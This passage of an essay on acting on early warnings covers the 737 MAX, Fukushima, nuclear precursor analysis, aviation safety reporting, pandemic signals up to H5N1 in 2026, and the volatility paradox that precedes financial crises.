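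None of the sociological theories fits this case especially well. The FAA's analysts estimated the risk within five weeks, and officials decided it was tolerable. They did not overlook the danger or slowly get used to it. The National Academy of Sciences later examined the FAA's method and found that the staff who used it had too little training and expertise, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

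### A wave on paper

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's northeast coast, for a tsunami 5.7 metres high. In 2002 a government body of earthquake scientists judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the deep trench off that coast, and put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% within 30 years.

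In April and May 2008, TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima would produce a wave of more than 15 metres. The company has described this as a trial calculation for reference. It also had lower estimates from two prefectural governments, made in 2007 and 2008, which did not exceed the height it already assumed. Press reports in Japan Report Plus' *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) describe how the high estimate reached an executive vice president. Managers asked an engineering society to study the matter and left the plant as it was.

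In June 2009 the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura demanded to know why a government panel had ignored new evidence of a huge tsunami in the ninth century. On 7 March 2011 TEPCO showed the nuclear regulator its high estimate of tsunami height at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, in a polite meeting of 30 to 40 minutes. Four days later a wave of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

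A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" in *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. Courts have disagreed about whether it was foreseeable. In 2022 a district court ordered the operator's former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. CNIC's *News Watch* reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and that in June the Tokyo High Court cancelled the payment. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the high court cancelled it because the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. A lawyer for the shareholders objected that by this logic nobody could ever be liable, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis.

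Courts have to decide whether the executives should have expected the wave, but a safety decision only requires comparing the cost of protection with the chance of a wave multiplied by the loss. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the shareholders put the loss at 22 trillion yen, or $153 billion. Even if the yearly chance of such a wave was only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was about $150 million a year, enough to pay for waterproof rooms for the backup generators fairly quickly. The case for a sea wall is less clear, because the actual earthquake was much larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation, and a wall with the height and location based on that calculation might not have held back the water.

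Of the four histories, Fukushima is the closest to Turner's description. Scientists, the company and the regulator each had part of the relevant information for years, and managers treated the worst estimate as a question for further study. Turner's theory also fits parts of the other cases. This is a strength, but also a weakness, because investigators can find some neglected contrary evidence before almost any accident.

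### How much time was left

In each case someone had given a specific warning months or years ahead.

| Accident | Specific warning | Time left | What people could have done in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Engineer's memo after Davis-Besse | 13 months | Tell operators to leave the pumps running |
| Challenger | Boisjoly's memo | 6 months | Launch only in warm weather |
| Columbia | Foam loss in October 2002 | 3 months | Delay flights until the study was complete |
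| Ethiopian Airlines | FAA estimate | 3 months | Ground the aircraft, or explain MCAS to pilots |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's calculation | Almost 3 years | Protect the backup generators |

These lead times were long enough for a cheap precaution or a pause, but some were too short for a permanent repair. In August 1985, a Thiokol supervisor estimated that several of the better designs for the booster joint would take years to introduce. An organisation that waits until it is sure will therefore often have only unpopular options left, such as grounding a fleet.

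### Turning an event into a probability

Nuclear regulators can learn from near misses without waiting for an accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a review group recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyse these precursors systematically, and the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

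The analysts work in steps:

1. A plant sends the NRC a report whenever something happens that meets the agency's criteria, such as the loss of a safety system.
2. Analysts discard the reports that clearly matter little. In 2024 they received 165 and discarded 141, as Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, records. They studied the other 24 in detail.
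3. They take a computer model of that particular plant. It lists the ways an emergency can begin, the equipment and human actions that could stop it, and the probability that each of these fails.
4. They change the model to match the event. Whatever failed gets a failure probability of 1, and everything else keeps its usual probability.
5. They add up the probabilities of all the sequences that still lead to core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability.

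Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The storm has already happened, and the first generator is certain to be unavailable. The second generator has a 0.05 chance of failing. If it does, a steam-driven pump that needs no mains power has a 0.1 chance of failing too, and in that case the operators have a 0.1 chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is

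1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000.

Often there is no storm, and inspectors simply discover that a generator has been out of order for a month. Analysts then calculate how much this raised the risk during that month. Suppose the plant loses its grid connection once in 25 years on average, so that the chance in 30 days is about 0.0033. Suppose too that with both generators working the conditional probability would have been 0.00005. The increase in risk is then

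0.0033 × (0.0005 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.0000015

or 1.5 in a million. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, the threshold that Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives, so the faulty generator would just qualify. A "significant" precursor is one of at least 1 in 1,000.

The estimated increase in risk from a real incident is often small. In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open when operated from its control-room switch. It was the same type of valve that had stuck open at Three Mile Island. Hunter (2025) estimated in *Final ASP Analysis* that the failure increased the probability of core damage by 3 in a million.

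This method corrects the main error in the near-miss experiments, where people were reassured by a harmless outcome. Analysts assess how many safeguards were left and how reliable those were, rather than relying on the fact that the core survived. A lucky escape and a well-controlled fault can therefore receive very different scores even though neither hurt anyone.

In one ten-year review, the NRC counted 138 precursors. The last significant one was at Davis-Besse in 2002. Acid in the cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the cavity during repairs. The programme's analysts could grade the danger afterwards but had not predicted it, because they can calculate risk only for the accident sequences in their models.

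American reactors appear to have become safer. They had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown at a power plant. If meltdowns had continued at a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, the probability of a record that good would have been about 1 in 20,000. The precursor programme can explain only part of the improvement, since the accident also led to better training, control rooms and procedures. People who wait for a warning can hope for nothing better than an accident like this one, which killed nobody directly and taught the industry a great deal.

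### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread an ambiguous chart and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way of warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

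The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report hazards, but few trusted the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Experienced analysts read it and may call the pilot to find out why the mistake happened. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, keep no copy of the name, and remove other details that could identify the flight. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. The account, without the identifying details, goes into a public database.

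The strip gives the pilot limited protection. If the FAA learns of the error another way, it will normally impose no penalty, as long as the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The authorities give up some chances to punish people, and in return they learn about errors that pilots would otherwise not have reported.

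Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to calculate how often an error occurs. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous, or only that pilots have started reporting the danger. The system is good at revealing that a hazard exists, while the NRC's programme can also estimate how serious it is.

The nuclear and aviation reporting systems both depend on a large supply of events that end without disaster and on an understanding of how accidents develop. Engineers can write down the sequences of failures that lead to a reactor accident, and experienced pilots can usually recognise how an accident develops in a cockpit. People also have to be able to report events without ruining their careers. American law requires nuclear plants to report and forbids them from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. AI companies have plenty of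 events, but nobody has a model of how an AI catastrophe develops that would let an analyst estimate how likely a given event was to lead to one.

### Warnings among the noise

All the cases above are flawed evidence because investigators chose them for ending in disaster, then looked back for warnings. Warnings that weren't followed by a disaster leave few records, since a safe shuttle landing doesn't prompt an inquiry.

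The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. She called evidence of a real danger a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". American officials had been reading secret Japanese messages and had many signs of a coming attack. But they also had signs pointing to the Philippines, Malaya and the Soviet Union, and Hawaii had already been through a false alarm in 1940. The signals became obvious only after the attack, when it was clear which messages mattered.

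The accident histories contain similar noise. When Columbia was lost, NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of the items whose failure could destroy a shuttle, so a waiver by itself did little to identify the dangerous ones. In November 2018, American pilots filed reports with NASA that the nose of a 737 MAX had dropped just after they switched on the autopilot. The cause was probably something other than MCAS, which does not operate with the autopilot on, but after the Ethiopian crash the reports looked like early warnings.

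The Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided that Columbia probably appeared to lose foam unusually often because cameras had recorded its flights more fully. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the block on the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, which at first looked like a pattern that NASA should have noticed. But cameras had captured the block on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and only 14 of Discovery's 30.

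The objection weakens the Fukushima case most, because experts disagreed and several official estimates were reassuring. It is much weaker for Challenger, where managers had the temperatures and seal inspections for earlier flights, and anyone could have compared them before the launch. It hardly applies to the 737 MAX, because FAA analysts had already identified the relevant evidence and written down their conclusion.

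Warnings of a catastrophe are worth investigating even when most of them are false. Suppose that only 1 alarming memo in 200 is right and that the accident it predicts would cost $2 billion. Grounding the fleet after every memo would be ruinous, but spending up to $10 million to check each one would be justified. A comparison of 24 flights costs almost nothing. The NRC applies this principle by screening every report at low cost and studying a few in depth. Its analysts score each event without waiting for a disaster, so its files also include warnings that did not come true.

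### How common are false alarms?

Critics of early action say that authorities who heed weak warnings will regulate many harmless things. To check this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for their paper *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They found 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

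They accepted only four as genuine false alarms: American measures against a maize disease, the swine flu programme of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and, with regard to consumers' health only, restrictions on irradiating food. Saccharin had caused bladder tumours in rats, but researchers later found that the process responsible does not apply to people. Many of the other alleged false alarms concerned real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. In some cases authorities had never regulated anything, and in others the dispute was about whether the remedy had created a new risk.

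In 2013 the European Environment Agency published an updated account by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which compared these cases with the agency's much larger collection of warnings that governments had ignored. Hansen and Tickner are right that critics often call warnings false alarms when they were not. But the count of 4 real false alarms among 88 alleged ones does not measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases came from published complaints and interviews rather than a random sample of regulations. The review also left out the many warnings that officials dismissed before they led to any rule, which make up most of the noise that Wohlstetter described.

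Under this classification, a substance whose safety remains uncertain is not a false alarm, but scientists can rarely prove that anything is harmless. A ban makes this even harder because it ends the use that would have supplied the evidence, which is an example of the hot stove effect. Some of the open cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody will ever be able to identify.

Counting cases also leaves out how much harm each one did. One needless ban on a valuable technology could do more harm than a dozen needless warning labels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related criticism of precaution in general. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that regulation brings its own risks, so a rule of always avoiding risk gives no guidance. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* attributes opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who demand very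 strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. That describes some opponents accurately, but it does not answer Sunstein's objection to counting the risks on only one side.

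## Pandemics and the outbreaks before them

In 1976, American officials acted early on a weak warning of a pandemic, and the precaution did more harm than the disease. A new influenza virus had infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One or two died, but most of the others were only mildly ill. Scientists worried because the virus seemed to descend from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 Americans. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a scientist who then headed a government research institute recalls that this belief rested on antibodies in survivors of 1918 and on the theory that the old virus had lived on in pigs.

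Some experts also thought a pandemic was due. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), by two officials who helped to run the response, quotes the virologist Edwin Kilbourne's observation that influenza pandemics come every 11 years. The next two came in 1977, from a different strain, and in 2009, after gaps of 9 and 32 years.

President Gerald Ford's government decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the campaign in December because the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary, for every 100,000 people who received it. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused about 450 extra cases.

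Making the vaccine was still reasonable. Even a 1% chance of another 1918 pandemic meant an expected loss of more than 5,000 lives. Vaccinating people was a separate decision, and by October about eight months had passed without a second outbreak. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for making both decisions at once. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and decided later whether to use it, although a fast pandemic might have spread before they could vaccinate enough people.

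### What officials learned from four outbreaks

| Outbreak | Size | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu in the United States, 1976 | About 200 infections | American officials began to plan before a new virus appeared |
| SARS, 2003 | 8,096 cases, 774 deaths | New international reporting rules, and central command structures in east Asia |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | About 284,000 deaths | Stockpiles, which later ran down |
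| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 185 cases, 38 deaths | Faster approval of tests in South Korea |

Countries drew different lessons from SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus. People with SARS rarely spread it before they were visibly ill, so health workers could stop it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Governments in the hardest-hit parts of Asia nevertheless prepared for something worse. The United Kingdom had four cases and no deaths, and its officials used SARS as their worst case for any new disease other than influenza. In 2019 they put that worst case at 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for pandemic influenza.

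The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* calls the reliance on SARS a "significant error". One expert witness told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. In the near-miss experiments' terms, Asian officials treated SARS as a disaster that almost happened, while British officials treated it as one that did not happen.

The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic spread around the world, but in Britain it did less damage than a typical influenza season. A committee of the Council of Europe accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the danger. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned Britain's only pandemic strategy, which was written in 2011 and covered just influenza.

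MERS, another coronavirus disease, reached South Korea with a single traveller and spread through hospitals. The outbreak was small but cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion in response spending. South Korea then changed its law to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and it authorised its first commercial Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 led to an even more useful institution. In 2017 governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for early vaccine research. It was backing Covid-19 vaccine candidates by about 20 January 2020, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide. Tools of this kind worked against a disease nobody had seen before, while Britain's plans worked badly because they depended on a guess about what the next disease would be like.

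After 2009, at least 11 expert panels and commissions issued 16 reports on preparing for pandemics, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations. That count comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main international review of the early pandemic.

### From the first signal to the pandemic

The same panel reconstructed the first months in detail in its main report and in a companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). On most dates in that period, a careful official could still have found an innocent explanation for the evidence.

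| Date | What people knew | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24–31 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, saw a cluster of unusual pneumonia, and the city announced 27 cases. Many patients had been to one seafood market. | Animals at the market had infected each patient separately. |
| 2–13 January 2020 | Laboratories identified a new coronavirus. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. | The virus passed between people rarely or not at all. |
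| 19–23 January | WHO and Chinese experts confirmed spread between people. Wuhan locked down with 830 reported cases. | Health workers could contain the disease, as they had contained SARS. |
| 30 January | WHO declared an international emergency. There were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. | Most patients abroad had been to China, so local spread might be small. |
| 11 March | WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries. | None |

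The market explanation was weak from the start. In late December, doctors treated a woman who had visited the market. Her husband and son, who had not been there, had similar chest scans. Later studies linked only 55 to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

It was unclear whether COVID-19 spread between people for 20 days, from the first public alert on 31 December 2019 until Chinese television carried the confirmation on 20 January. WHO's emergency committee then split over whether to declare an international emergency, and WHO declared one 10 days after the confirmation. WHO first called the outbreak a "pandemic" 41 days after that, and many countries began concerted action only around then. By this count, governments lost more time after spread between people was confirmed than before.

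The division is not quite so clear, because people still disagreed in February about how deadly the virus was and how often people without symptoms passed it on. Many countries added to this uncertainty by at first testing only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so their tests could hardly find local spread. The Independent Panel also thinks that governments chose to "wait and see" because it looked cheaper than acting. It argues that WHO should have advised them in early January to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. Because most clusters of unexplained pneumonia never become pandemics, this default seems sensible for a new respiratory disease only if the first measures are cheap ones, such as screening, testing and protective equipment for hospital staff.

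Britain offers a harder test of whether information was the problem. Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the British Covid inquiry, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Her *Module 2 Report* cites modelling that estimated a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. The estimate depends on how far people would have changed their behaviour without an order. Hallett also thinks the lockdown might have been unnecessary if ministers had introduced milder restrictions sooner.

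By the autumn of 2020, scientists understood the virus much better, testing had improved, and experts had long predicted a second wave. The British governments were late again, and a lack of warning was not the cause of this second delay.

### Did experience help?

The Independent Panel studied 28 countries in depth and found that those that acted early did much better. Six of them tried to stamp out the virus: China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Several had suffered from SARS or MERS, and the panel reports that they adapted plans from those outbreaks.

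This comparison is weaker than it looks because the panel chose its countries partly for their good or bad results. New Zealand did well with almost no experience of SARS. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, but its death rate in the first year of Covid-19 was far higher than New Zealand's or South Korea's. China had more SARS cases than any other country, but its officials did not confirm until 20 January that the new virus spread between people. Countries also differed in island borders, trust in government and the date of their first cases. Better evidence comes from particular decisions, such as South Korea's testing law or the announcements by Taiwan and Hong Kong by 1 January that they would screen travellers.

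The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the United States came first. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between a country's score and either its speed in detecting Covid-19 or its death rate. Several other early studies found that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

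Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, showed that the correlation between countries' preparedness scores and death rates changed sign over time. Among large European Union countries and the United Kingdom, it was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. This may be because early figures mostly reflected where the virus arrived first and which countries counted deaths properly, while later ones also reflected access to vaccines.

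Even the later correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation between a small number of similar countries. The index may have measured what a country could do, but not whether its leaders would do it. Counting excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal years, removes some of the errors in official figures. But *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the differences between countries as not fully explained.

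### What four centuries of epidemics can show

Historical records provide some evidence of how often pandemics happen, even if they can't identify the next one. In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues collected data on epidemics since 1600. They measured the intensity of each as deaths per year divided by the world's population, then fitted a curve to the whole range of intensities. On this curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so the researchers let the rate change over time.

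Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 now occurs about once in 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. This is a chance of 0.25% a year, or 22% in a century. The interval looks narrow because it covers only statistical error, not epidemics that nobody recorded or future changes in how often new diseases appear. They think the yearly chance could triple in the coming decades as people disturb more animal habitats. At that rate, the chance over a century would be 53%.

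Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used 2,500 years of data to calculate the deadliest pandemic's share of all pandemic deaths. If deaths per pandemic had a finite average, this share would shrink towards zero as more pandemics were counted, but it stayed large. The tail of the distribution is so heavy that the average appears to be infinite.

As with wars, the size of the human population sets a limit. Cirillo and Taleb allow for it by converting each death toll y into a new number z, where L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population:

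z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

The conversion hardly changes ordinary death tolls. With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 50 million becomes about 50.2 million. But as a toll approaches the whole population, the converted value, z, grows without limit, so the standard mathematics of extreme values applies. Converting the result back gives a large but finite average.

A reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of curve. A power law, the kind of curve that leads to an infinite average, fits the larger of the 72 epidemics in the data well, but so does a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster. For an epidemic that kills more than 33,000 people, the power law gives a 6.3% chance of more than 100 million deaths, and the log-normal gives 2.6%. For more than a billion deaths, the figures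 are 2.9% and 0.4%. No epidemic on record has killed a billion people, so the data can't show which curve is right.

Old death tolls are also rough guesses, and medicine has changed since most of these epidemics. The estimates are still good enough to reject the idea that Covid-19 was a freak event, and researchers could have made them without waiting for it to happen.

### Bird flu in late 2026

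H5N1 bird flu may lead to a pandemic, or it may be one more in a long series of spillovers in which an animal infects a person and the virus spreads no further. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) reports 1,005 human cases worldwide from 2003 to early October 2026. Almost half of these patients died, although doctors probably missed many mild infections.

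In the United States, the virus has spread among dairy cattle since 2024. A European assessment of 1 December, which appears in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), counts 76 human cases in the country since April 2024. Of those infected, 46 had contact with dairy cattle, 24 with poultry operations and 3 with other animals, while the other 3 had no known contact with animals. Five of the cases came in October and November 2026, in Washington and Oregon. One of these five was the first death that WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) links to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings.

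The CDC, the main US public health agency, still rates the risk to the public as low in its *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) because investigators have found no spread between people in the country. The agency analyzed the virus from the Washington patient who died and found no mutations that would help it spread or make it more dangerous, according to Xinhua's *美国今年首现人感染禽流感病毒死亡病例* (2026).

Almost 24 years without an H5N1 pandemic are good evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the yearly risk had been 20%, the chance of going this long without a pandemic would have been about 0.5%. But the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 12%, and even this bound assumes that the virus and its hosts have stayed the same, which is false because the spread among cattle is new.

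More cases among farm workers would add little, because both explanations predict them while herds are infected. A death in someone who was already ill is also weak evidence. Several other observations would separate the two explanations better:

- **Infections in sequence.** If a farm worker fell ill and a relative who never visited the farm followed several days later, spread between them would be likely. If both fell ill on the same day, they more probably shared a source.
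- **More patients without animal contact.** The share in the United States is now about 4%. A rise would suggest hidden spread, provided that investigators had questioned and tested people in the same way as before.
- **Antibodies in people who avoid animals.** Blood surveys could reveal mild infections that doctors never saw.
- **Genetic changes that suit human airways.** These would matter most if the same changes appeared in several patients who shared no farm.

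An infected relative is much stronger evidence that a virus can spread between people than another infected farm worker is. Suppose the chance that a virus can already do so is 1%. If investigations would find an infected relative half the time with such a virus, and 5% of the time with one that people catch only from animals, finding one raises the chance to about 9%. If another infected farm worker is only 1.1 times as likely when the virus can spread between people, that case raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%.

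Officials often lack the details they need to apply such tests. The two Oregon patients' viruses had the same version of one surface gene. The patients may have caught the virus from cattle in related outbreaks, or one may have infected the other. To tell which, investigators would have to know who had contact with which animals, and Oregon has published no such details about the second patient. In another November case, a traveller from Vietnam tested positive at the Chinese border, but later tests in Vietnam were negative. He had no known contact with animals, and his household contacts tested negative too. He may have had a brief infection from an animal nobody identified, or the first test may have been wrong.

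Herriman (2026), in *Oregon reports its first human bird flu case of 2026*, reports that a state medical official called the case evidence that surveillance was working. That is a fair reading of how the case was found, but good detection doesn't show that the virus is harmless.

Even spread between people does not prove that a virus will cause a pandemic. The virus at Fort Dix passed among soldiers and then died out, perhaps because it needed crowded barracks. Officials would want to see a virus continue through several rounds of infection in ordinary communities, but by then they might have lost much of their time to prepare. They therefore have to start cheap preparations on weaker evidence and agree in advance which signs would trigger stronger measures.

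In December 2025, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) published a guide of this kind, which matches public health measures to defined scenarios. One possible measure is to vaccinate people who work with animals. ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of national plans. Of the 27 countries that replied, 8 had recommendations on H5 vaccination, 8 were preparing them and 11 had no plans. Only 5 had begun to vaccinate.

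## Financial crises and the calm before them

Quiet years can make a financial system more fragile, because people who have seen few losses borrow more, and heavier borrowing makes the next fall in prices more damaging. A bird flu virus does not become more dangerous because of quiet years. At NASA, the normalisation of deviance changed what managers would accept, but it did not change the shuttle's rubber rings. Finance is the hardest case for the claim that waiting reveals danger, because during a boom the system's record improves while the risk grows.

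### How calm leads to borrowing

The American economist Hyman Minsky summed up the idea in the 1970s as "stability is destabilizing". As Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, describe the theory and later research on it, the process has roughly four steps:

1. Prices move little for several years, so volatility, the usual measure of how widely they swing, is low.
2. Lenders feel safer. Banks' own risk rules also let them hold more assets, because those rules use recent volatility as an input.
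3. Credit grows, and banks increase their leverage, the ratio of their assets to their own money. The quality of new loans gets worse, but few borrowers default at first.
4. Defaults eventually rise. Banks with little money of their own have to sell assets, which pushes prices down further. Volatility jumps, and the same risk rules force many banks to sell at once.

In Minsky's account, people become too optimistic. In 2014 Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov showed that a similar result can occur in a model even when investors understand the economy perfectly. When outside shocks become smaller, these investors reasonably borrow more, which increases the danger from their own forced sales. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox.

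### Value-at-risk in calm years

Many banks limit their risk with a figure called value-at-risk (VaR). A 99% monthly VaR is the loss that a bank expects to exceed in only one month out of a hundred. Banks usually estimate it from recent prices. If price changes follow a bell curve, the formula is

VaR = 2.33 × monthly volatility × value of the holding

Suppose a bank has 100 of its own money, borrows the rest of what it invests, and keeps its VaR at or below 14. It starts with 300 invested. Over several calm years, measured volatility falls from 2% a month to 0.5%.

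| Recent monthly volatility | VaR of the original holding | Largest holding within the limit | Loss if prices fall 20% | Fall that would wipe out the bank's own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 300 | 60 | 33% |
| 1% | 7 | 600 | 120 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 1,200 | 240 | 8% |

The bank has broken no rule, and if it expands to the limit each time, its reported VaR is 14 in every row. But a 20% fall, which it could have survived at first, would now cost it more than twice its own money.

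A much smaller fall could start a wave of selling. If prices drop by 5%, the bank with a holding of 1,200 loses 60 and has 1,140 left. If measured volatility then returns to 2%, the limit is 300 again, and the bank has to sell about three quarters of its holding. Other banks with the same rule are selling at the same time.

After 2008, regulators partly corrected this by requiring large banks to add a second VaR figure, calculated from a period of severe stress instead of recent months. The limit therefore loosens less in calm years, but the second figure only prepares banks for a crisis about as bad as the one in the data.

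### When a quiet record is bad news

The earlier calculations about quiet years were based on a constant yearly risk. If calm raises the risk, a long period without a crisis can be a reason for more concern.

Suppose an economist considers two theories equally likely. In one, the risk of a crisis is always 4% a year, and in the other, it starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with every quiet year. The probability of 15 quiet years in a row is 0.54 under the first theory and 0.47 under the second. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.15, so after 15 quiet years the economist can hardly tell which theory is right. But under the second theory, the next year's risk has reached about 15%. Averaging over both theories, the economist should now put the next year's risk at about 9%, almost four times the 2.5% at the start.

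The growth rate in this example is invented, so the question is whether calm periods really do come before crises.

### Two centuries of calm and crisis

Danielsson and colleagues collected monthly share prices for 60 countries, in two cases going back to 1800, and compared them with a list of 259 banking crises. For each country, they calculated each year's volatility and a slow-moving trend, using only information available at the time. They measured how far volatility was above or below that trend.

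Danielsson and colleagues found that unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once they accounted for other causes, such as inflation and government debt. When low volatility lasted five years, each 1% below trend went with a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. The rise was smaller when it lasted one year (0.64%) or ten (0.84%). They suggest that a short calm does not change people's expectations, while after a very long one people see the calm as normal and stop increasing their risks.

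They also tested the steps between calm and crisis. Credit grew unusually fast after long calm periods in data for 37 countries since the 1960s. The leverage of financial institutions did too, in data for 31 countries since the 1980s. Low volatility was a moderately good warning sign by itself. If we picked one crisis year and one ordinary year at random and used low volatility to judge which was more dangerous, we would pick the crisis year 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

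The result disappears before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships, and in a sample of 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. Danielsson and colleagues reply that this sample contains too few crises, which is plausible, since more than half of the countries had none. But a researcher in 2006 with only recent data from rich countries would therefore have found no reason to worry.

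### The warnings before 2008

In August 2005, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned them that investment managers had an incentive to take tail risks, which are easy to conceal because they rarely cause losses (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). Managers gained much more when they did well than they lost when they did badly, and investors judged them against their rivals.

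Rajan's example was a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. If the guarantees earn 1 a month but carry a 1 in 200 chance each month of losing 250, they lose money on average. Yet about 74% of such managers would go five years without a loss and look highly skilled. A 99% VaR would show no risk, because the loss occurs in less than one month in a hundred.

Rajan also argued that managers copied one another, and that banks kept the most complicated part of the risks they sold. He thought these changes might have raised the still small probability of a "catastrophic meltdown". He wrote of the calm of recent years that the "absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". He admitted that nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system.

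Donald Kohn, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He pointed out that output and inflation had been much steadier for twenty years, that asset prices had not become more volatile, and that option prices implied that traders expected the calm to continue. New financial products had spread risk among more people, and he thought this made the system more resilient. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite", according to Business Standard's *India envy*.

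Most of Kohn's evidence could not settle the disagreement, because Minsky's theory also predicts low volatility before a crisis. His better evidence was that the financial system withstood a real test from 2001 to 2003, when banks kept lending even though share prices fell sharply and many companies defaulted. But Rajan had already argued that a fall in share prices may do less damage than trouble in credit markets, which is where the 2007 crisis began.

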